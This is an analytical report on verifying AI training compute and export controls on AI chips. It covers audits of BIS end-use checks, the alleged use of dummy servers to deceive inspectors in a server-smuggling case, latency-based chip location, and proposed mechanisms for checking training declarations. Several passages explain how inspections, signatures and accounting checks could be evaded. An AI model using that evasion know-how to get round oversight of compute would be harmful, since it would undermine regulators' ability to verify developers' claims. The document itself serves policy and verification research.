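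Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. The Commission can already demand a developer's logs and fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to be careful, but the Commission would still need evidence from another source to know that a week was missing from the logs.

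## Where exported AI chips are: licences, inspections and dummy servers

The hardware method of estimating training compute assumes that someone knows which chips were used. US officials also want to know which country the most advanced AI chips are in, because US law restricts their sale to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences and investigates breaches, is responsible for tracking them. Once a server has left the United States, BIS relies mainly on paperwork that the buyer and seller prepared, though it occasionally sends an officer to inspect the server.

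### The records behind one shipment

A controlled sale usually leaves the following records.

| Record | Who writes it | Who keeps it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Buyer and seller | Both | Where the goods go after delivery |
| End-user statement | The buyer, naming who will use the goods | The seller, who may pass it to BIS | Whether the statement is true |
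| Licence, with its conditions | BIS, relying on the application | BIS and the exporter | Whether anyone followed the conditions |
| Export declaration | The exporter or its shipping agent | The government's trade database | Any journey after the declared destination |
| Airway bill or bill of lading | The carrier, from the shipper's description | Carrier, exporter and buyer | What is in the box |
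| Inspection report | A BIS officer, after a visit | BIS's case database | Where the goods went afterwards |

Only the inspection report contains evidence that the government gathered for itself after the goods arrived. BIS makes two kinds of visit abroad, which it calls end-use checks. A pre-licence check, made before the goods ship, should establish that the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as declared.

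BIS specialists choose what to check by searching shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. Before a visit, they ask the exporter for the licence, the declaration, the shipping documents and a product description, although BIS doesn't require the specialists to obtain any of these. Each check ends in one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means that there are signs of a breach, such as goods sent on to someone else. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had no office at the address. Buyers rated unfavourable or unverified should go on an internal watch list, so that BIS looks more closely at their future licence applications.

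### Two audits of the inspectors

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 of these checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, when there were 9,349,553 exports to those destinations, or about 14,600 per check.

These figures cover all goods, not just chips, so they don't give the odds that an officer visited a particular shipment of AI servers. Those odds were probably higher than one in 14,600, since specialists pick the shipments that look risky. But the public version of the audit has no separate figure for chips and omits the categories of goods in the checks that went wrong.

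Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's database. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of these, so BIS lost the chance to confirm what had happened to goods worth about $1.75 million. For the other 76, a specialist had missed the deadline for submitting the result, which is ten days for a favourable result and five for any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, eight of them for two years or more. The auditors write that "most" of the 76 visits had taken place, so the number of visits never made may be slightly higher than 23.

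The list of open checks included both visits that had never happened and finished visits that were still marked open. The database can't send reminders, so managers could tell the two apart only by opening the files one at a time, and they learned of the problem from the auditors. BIS has no plans to add reminders to the current database and intends to overhaul its computer systems instead.

The backlog also left the watch list incomplete. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not added the Chinese companies involved to the list, and in five cases it had not opened the investigation its rules require. Anyone who screened a licence application from one of the unlisted companies against the list would have found no match, although a BIS officer had already reported a problem. BIS acted on the 13 cases after the auditors raised them.

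BIS agreed to both of the audit's recommendations, which call for supervisors to track each check and report on it. It rejected the finding that its enforcement for China had been inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. Its objection to the wording is reasonable, since the auditors did not assess BIS's criminal investigations. The auditors replied that these checks are BIS's main way of confirming that buyers haven't diverted goods. In its answer to the audit, BIS did not dispute the 23 missing visits.

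The auditors took their list of 642 checks from BIS's database, so the list would leave out any check that a specialist promised but never entered. They also published their findings 21 months after the end of the period they studied.

A month earlier, the same watchdog had published *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), on checks related to Russia and Belarus. BIS made 676 of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed 157 and found that for 111, the database lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. When asked, specialists supplied documents for 79 but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors had based the final ratings largely on summaries.

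Watch list entries were again often late. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a timely entry, and 15 led to none. The longest delay was 706 days. One company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and didn't answer BIS's request. The officer recommended putting it on the public Unverified List, which warns exporters about such buyers, but nobody nominated it.

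The auditors examined every unfavourable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones. They chose those 25 by judgement, so the results can't be used to estimate how many of the 544 were wrong. BIS stops looking into a shipment once its check is rated favourable, so a wrong favourable rating is the most harmful kind of error.

Almost 20% of BIS's checks aimed at Russia and Belarus had a result other than favourable, which BIS cited as evidence that its checks work. The checks did find suspicious buyers, but most of that 20% were visits that officers couldn't complete. The rate also covers only shipments that specialists had already chosen as risky, and the specialists chose them in different ways. One searched the previous 12 months of transactions and another went back five years, and most did not say whether they used BIS's written criteria.

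BIS also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it ought to check, saying that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. That concern is reasonable, but BIS already sets annual targets for these checks, as the auditors noted, so an assessment would only require it to justify the number.

The Inspector General had already found in 2020 that some checks stayed open for years because no supervisor gave a final rating. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to choose shipments to check. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' majority staff reported in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) that BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork fixes. BIS says it makes few checks because its staff and money are limited.

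### The server case

An inspection can take place on time and still check the wrong equipment. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men over servers allegedly sent to China without a licence (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of an American server maker, which the press has identified as Super Micro Computer. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

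According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. The maker often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics firm repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming the buyer as the end user, so that the maker would approve the sales.

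If that account is right, most of the paperwork was accurate. The purchase orders and the deliveries to Southeast Asia were real, but the end-user records were false. An auditor who compared the end-user records with the orders and delivery papers would have found no discrepancy, because every document named the same buyer.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the prosecutors' announcement. News reports often give this as the value of the diverted technology, but the only figure the announcement gives for servers actually sent to China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers diverted in those few weeks were worth nearly 300 times as much as all the goods in the 23 checks that BIS never made. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how much of the value at risk an inspection programme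 has covered.

The maker's compliance team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for inspections by staging thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a later Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express, citing the indictment, reports that Sun helped stage dummies in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Before that visit, he and another broker had put labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes.

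The announcement does not include either set of inspectors' conclusions. The replicas were used again in December, which suggests that the August audit had not exposed them.

In this case, the people under inspection controlled the serial-number stickers, so a match between a sticker and the maker's sales list shows only that the sticker is in the warehouse. The August auditors also worked for a company whose director was allegedly part of the scheme, so they were less independent than they appeared.

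An inspector could get better evidence by choosing a server, having it switched on and checking its chips' identities electronically, a check that a replica would fail. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, one such test is enough to find out. If the owner has replaced only a tenth of them, testing 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one replica, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. The inspector has to pick the servers, because an owner who picks them could keep a few real ones for the test.

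On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove the case against the others or every figure in the indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and in August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

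Prosecutors have brought similar cases elsewhere. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan charged nine people in August, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. In early October, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

### Who owns the buyer

Even if a server stays at its declared location, the sale may need a licence because of who owns the buyer. For example, a subsidiary of a Chinese company can rent a building in Malaysia and order chips under a Malaysian name. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one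 if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself is.

BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it to another place in the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that companies then asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS issued the guidance a year later to answer them.

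Nobody outside the trade knows how many chips went to Chinese-owned buyers abroad during that year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, treats the guidance as an admission that American firms made illicit sales, and points to a surge in purchase orders to Southeast Asia (*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China*, 2026). The surge is weak evidence, because the region was also in a data-centre boom. BIS says the guidance clarifies a rule that had been in force since 2023. BIS also told data centres that may have received such chips without a licence that they could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

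To count those sales, an auditor would need to know each buyer's ultimate parent on the date of the sale, which isn't on the shipping papers. Exporters usually get this information from the buyer or a commercial database, and both can be out of date. Suppose a hypothetical exporter has 400 foreign customers and checks their ownership once a year. If 2% of them change their ultimate parent in a year, the ageing formula from the first section implies that about four ownership records are wrong on average, and about eight just before the next check. Few of the new parents will be Chinese, but a single server customer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

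The rules also change, so the auditor has to apply those in force at the time. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China. It now considers applications case by case under strict conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Nvidia's H200, one of the chips named in the server indictment, later became available to Chinese customers under licence.

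Since 19 November 2026, whether a data centre's operator needs a licence can also depend on who its customers are. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce rule under which an operator can need a licence if it starts using covered chips already in its building to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. A data centre can sign a new customer within hours, while companies rarely change owners, so customer records will go out of date much faster than ownership records.

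### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A location check that doesn't depend on labels or paperwork can use the speed of light. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took. The signal had to go there and back, so if the reply took t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres satisfies

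d ≤ 300 × t / 2 = 150 × t

The random number stops anyone from recording an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about two thirds of its full speed, so the real limit on the chip's distance is usually tighter. An auditor should be careful with the tighter limit, because a chip replying over a faster route, such as a radio link, could be farther away than it allows.

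| Time until the reply | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest if every signal goes by ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

If a chip is supposed to be in a data centre near a landmark in Singapore, a reply within 10 ms shows that it isn't on the Chinese island of Hainan or anywhere in mainland China. Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 13 ms to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and relaying the message through a machine in Singapore doesn't help, because the distant chip still has to sign the reply.

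A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested or take a roundabout route. The method is also much less useful near a border. If a landmark in Hanoi gets a reply in 3 ms, that shows only that the chip is within 450 km, and the Chinese city of Nanning is about 330 km away. More landmarks help, since the chip has to be within range of all of them, but somebody has to build them and make sure their measurements can be trusted.

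The location check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. A smuggler has the physical access that attacks like TEE.fail require, and anyone who extracts the key can sign in the chip's place from a computer near the landmark. Chips that are switched off or disconnected can't answer, so an auditor has to decide how to treat a missing answer. In the server case, the buyer claimed that its machines were in storage, and real servers in sealed boxes would have failed to answer just as replicas would. It would have been sensible to ask for some of the machines to be switched on in front of an inspector.

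### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips are. It isn't law yet. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

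The act would let the Commerce Department choose which "chip security mechanism" to require on covered exports, so it might not require location checks by signal delay. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year to impose the requirement and lists several mechanisms that would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips themselves.

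Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a buyer with warning could move hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the server case supports the objection, since prosecutors describe replicas staged for two separate inspections. If the department chose on-site audits, it would be relying on the method the defendants allegedly prepared for, and it would need far more audits than the 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in five years. Attestations would be weaker still, because end-user statements are already attestations and can be false.

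The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. This claim rests on his account alone, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

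On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing on export controls, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its existing tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. Their operators install a program on their servers, which sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses these readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Operators can show the results to BIS during an inspection.

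The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but this doesn't show how many are missing, because a buyer who had sent its servers to China would have no reason to install the program. To find the missing chips, an auditor would have to check the list of chips sold for those that never report. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply, although it also plans physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not given a timetable either, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

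TecnoAndroid also reports that the tool can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Of the three chips The Indian Express lists from the server indictment, the B200 is a Blackwell chip, and the H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation. For Hopper chips, the tool would have to rely on readings sent by the operator's server, which a dishonest operator might be able to forge.

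So Nvidia and the industry association may both be partly right. Software can locate the chips of a customer who cooperates, and Nvidia already uses it to do so, but nobody has yet shown publicly that it can locate the chips of a customer who has every reason to cheat. The bill requires "reliable verification" only as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so the Commerce Department could accept verification that works only when customers cooperate.

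Even a perfect location check would not be enough to enforce the November rule on customers. A data centre in Malaysia could hold every chip it bought, with each one responding to the check within a millisecond, and still rent them all to a company in Shenzhen. An auditor would need the data centre's contracts and usage records, or some way to measure what the chips compute.

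## Proposals to check compute records independently

Auditors still depend mostly on operators' reports to learn what a data centre's chips compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none of the three had an independent technical way to confirm a reported training compute figure. Researchers have been publishing designs for such a check since 2023. Most are meant for a treaty between rival states that each want proof the other isn't secretly training a forbidden model, but a national regulator could use most of the same parts to check a company.

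Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, break the problem into four claims that an auditor has to check:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres are missing from the declarations.

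A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If an auditor would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, the whole system catches a careful cheat about 40% of the time.

The proposals fit together as one design. Officials register the chips, and owners declare what they use them for. Auditors compare the declared work with what the chips could have done and re-run a random sample of it. Eventually, the hardware signs a record of its own work.

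### Registering the chips

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity and track it from manufacture to disposal. Ansari thinks this is achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. The registry would record who owns how many chips, but not what they compute. Owners would have to disclose how many machines they have and where. Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than models or code, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

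*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which later designs build on, also proposes that each registered chip store evidence of the training done on it. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model then in its memory and store a hash of the copy. An inspector who later examined the chip would read the hash and ask the owner for records of the training that produced it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

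Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction q of the owner's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, the number s that an inspector must pick at random to find at least one with probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If an owner has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, a run of just under 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,800 of them (3.8%) for 30 days, even at full speed. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 would hold at least one, so q, the share of all the owner's chips that hold a copy, is about 3.6%. Inspecting 63 chips a month then gives a 90% chance of finding the run. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because a copy saved before the model crossed the limit is not evidence of a violation.

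Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast, catching a run of that size within a month would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would need about 1,160 inspectors.

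### Matching declared work against capacity

Compute accounting means matching declared workloads against the total capacity of a data centre to find computation nobody declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. The operator declares the following (all figures are invented):

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
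| One large training run | 90 | 42% |
| Answering customers' requests | 75 | 35% |
| Experiments and tests | 25 | 12% |
| Repairs and idle time | 15 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 11 | 5% |

The unexplained 5% is as much work as 5,100 chips could do running day and night for the whole period. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, it amounts to

11,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The gap is large enough to include the training of an undeclared model above the European threshold, but poor bookkeeping could also explain it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor with an ambiguous finding should first ask for clarification, then investigate the discrepancy, and only later demand more intrusive access or a temporary pause.

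To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the auditor has to reduce the unexplained chip-hours to below about 6.9 million, or 3.2% of this data centre's capacity. Larger data centres need more accurate accounts. With a million chips, the limit would be 0.32%. Gaps in separate quarters can also add up. If 2% goes unexplained in each of two consecutive quarters, neither gap is large enough for such a run, but together they could hold 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues propose setting the limit for each check below the legal limit, for example at half, to allow for such combinations.

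The declared entries deserve as much suspicion as the gap. The operator says that the training run used 90 million chip-hours. Suppose the auditor calculates from the model's size and training data that the run took 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at 32% utilisation. That is believable, but if they actually ran at 40%, the run would have needed only 72 million chip-hours, leaving 18 million for other uses. That is more than the unexplained 5%, and it would be hidden in an entry that looks accounted for. To rule this out, the auditor needs to know the best utilisation that the operator could have achieved with that model on those machines. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the open research problems.

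Accounting of this kind can start from the records of chip-hours, chip types and network use that cloud companies already keep to bill their customers. Ansari rates this source as usable today. These records would have shown the forgotten fine-tuning run in the earlier European example if the developer had rented its chips, because 2,000 chips running for two weeks would be billed as 672,000 chip-hours. The records show how much each customer computes but not its code or data. They don't cover companies that own their data centres, including several of the largest developers.

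### Re-running a sample

Accounting shows that the chips were busy, but not that they were doing the declared work. An auditor can check this by repeating some of the work. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the training data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains the model on the data declared for the segment between that checkpoint and the next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

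Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so auditors would repeat a random sample of its segments. If a fraction q of the segments is false, the chance that n random re-runs include at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 1% of segments false and 300 re-runs, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, the chance with 300 re-runs falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. The auditor has to choose the segments after the developer has committed to the complete transcript, for example by handing over its hash. Otherwise the developer could prepare honest records only for the chosen segments.

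A transcript for a run of 10^26 FLOP might have 10,000 segments, in which case re-running 300 of them would take 3% of the original computation. Using more, shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for the check, but each checkpoint takes up storage. For a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 8 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Detecting a large fraud takes far fewer re-runs. To disguise an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP as part of this one, the developer would have to falsify about 10% of the segments, and 29 re-runs would find at least one of them with 95% probability.

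The comparison would be easy if repeating a segment gave exactly the same weights, but it usually doesn't. Chips round their results, the order in which thousands of them add up partial sums can vary with timing, and the tiny differences grow as training continues. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the two results are close enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure from earlier work. Call the weights at the start of the segment W₀, the weights the developer declared at the end W, and the auditor's own result W′. The reproduction error is

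‖W′ − W‖ / ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. A segment passes if the error is below a tolerance.

The tolerance must be strict enough to catch false segments but loose enough that honest ones rarely fail. If hardware noise made 1% of honest segments fail, an auditor who re-ran 300 would find at least one failure in 95% of entirely honest transcripts, the same rate as in the example with 1% false segments. The test can distinguish the two cases only if honest segments fail much less often. Even if only one in 10,000 failed, an honest developer would face a false alarm in about 3% of audits, so the sensible response to one failure is to repeat that segment several times.

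Choi and colleagues tried these ideas on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. They also developed a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment. It relies on memorization: a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If the developer claims that a segment used certain data, the model's score on a sample of those data should jump at that checkpoint. Using 1% of the data, this test distinguished honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. It also exposed made-up checkpoints. They estimated that the new tests would add 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any re-runs.

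The memory test can't detect data that the developer used but didn't declare, because the auditor doesn't know which passages to test. Omitting data is the more important kind of lie for compute thresholds. Choi and colleagues simulated it by adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code). The memory test didn't detect the additions, but the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy. They say that their methods would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and small direct changes to the weights.

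Their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the European threshold is roughly 1.5 million times higher. They found that the memory effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training. Their full method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and the defence against forged transcripts requires the developer to fix the data in advance. The method therefore leaves out much of the fast-growing post-training described earlier.

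In the newest experiments, the developer's own machines do most of the checking. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add software that computes a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and records it in a signed chain, where each entry depends on the one before. The software also immediately repeats a random 1% of updates and compares the results. They tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest model, split across two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software almost always detected added, removed and swapped data when the amount was large enough to matter for deliberately poisoning a model, and it caught the additions that the memory test of Choi and colleagues missed.

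If each false update has a 1% chance of being among those repeated, a developer who falsifies ten updates has about a 10% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 300 has about a 95% chance. The weak point is that the checking software runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose of helping scientists trust each other's published results, but a company with billions at stake, or a state, might well be able to do either. The signed chain also covers only its own run, so it wouldn't reveal a second, secret run on other chips.

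### Checking without seeing

All these re-runs require someone to handle the training data, the code and the weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the auditor with them. Shavit proposes running the auditor's programs on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust and that would release only a verdict. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such a facility "a tall order" for rival states.

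A zero-knowledge proof, like the cryptographic proof described earlier for a model's outputs, would avoid the problem because it reveals nothing except that a statement is true. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each update in a training run followed from committed data and weights. These proofs could be combined into one certificate for the whole run. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that they are much harder to produce than proofs about a model's answers because training is long, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion parameters would need up to 11 hours per update on the same equipment.

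Some proofs take less computation but certify something different. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that a model with a particular design and committed weights gets a claimed score on a given set of texts. The auditor can verify the score without seeing the weights. That could be valuable for a law about capability, but it doesn't help with a compute threshold, because the proof doesn't establish how much computation produced the weights.

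A trusted hardware device could monitor an AI chip's activity while reporting very little of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the instructions and data passing through, and signs statements about them. The processors on thousands of chips can combine their statements into one, such as that a model took less than some number of FLOP to train. The auditor would not learn the exact total. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign anything.

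Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every state can examine it. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. The device could also enforce rules, for example by running only with a current licence. This would make it more useful to a treaty body but less acceptable to countries that import chips. Ansari concludes that better engineering can't remove the objection that a few chip-producing states would be able to switch off everyone else's computers. An agreement could partly answer that objection by limiting the device to signing statements.

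Existing chips have some of the necessary parts. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has counters for the operations it performs and a protected mode that can sign statements about the software it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used such protected modes in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But the H100's counters are designed for finding faults, and software with enough access can interfere with them. Its protected mode didn't support work spread over many chips, which all large training runs need, although Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation. Ansari considers the counters useful for regulators dealing with cooperative companies, and sealed devices better for treaties.

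### Power readings and network limits

Some measurements don't require access to the chips. A data centre's electricity use is hard to hide and already metered, and Ansari rates it as usable today for a rough estimate of activity. Small training runs would be hard to detect this way, however. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day in training, or 150 kW on average. A building with 100,000 modern chips might draw 100 MW, so a run of that size would change the reading by about 0.15%. An inspector also can't tell training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

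Software that combines power with other signals does better. In one experiment that Ansari reports, it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. The operators in that experiment weren't trying to disguise anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from power readings will be difficult when a state wants to mislead whoever is checking them.

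Network monitoring reveals more about a workload, but it also exposes more, including the data developers most want to protect. Baker and colleagues describe taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared workload. Taps could be added to existing machines, but no suitable method exists yet for analyzing the data they copy.

An alternative is to limit the network rather than inspect the data. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send out only a small amount of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, one such group would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could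 confirm the limit by examining the cables and equipment, without seeing any code. The operator would not have to reveal secrets, but it could no longer switch the same chips to large-scale training.

That reasoning holds only if slow connections prevent joint training, and they are becoming less of an obstacle. Ansari reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones, but a limit that was tight enough in 2024 may be too loose by the time an agreement includes it.

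### How ready the parts are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as "deployable" (working systems or functional prototypes exist), "near-term" (engineers could build it without fundamental research), "needs research" (plausible, but with no working prototype) or "speculative" (only a concept). The table shows the mechanisms that matter most here and what the developer or data centre would have to reveal for each.

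| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it exposes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours per customer | Customers' scale of activity | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Rough level of activity | Little | Deployable; near-term for recognising AI |
| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are there and intact | Layout of the building | Deployable |
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips | Number and place of chips | Near-term |
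| Limits on network speed | That a group of chips can't easily join a large run | How the chips connect | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
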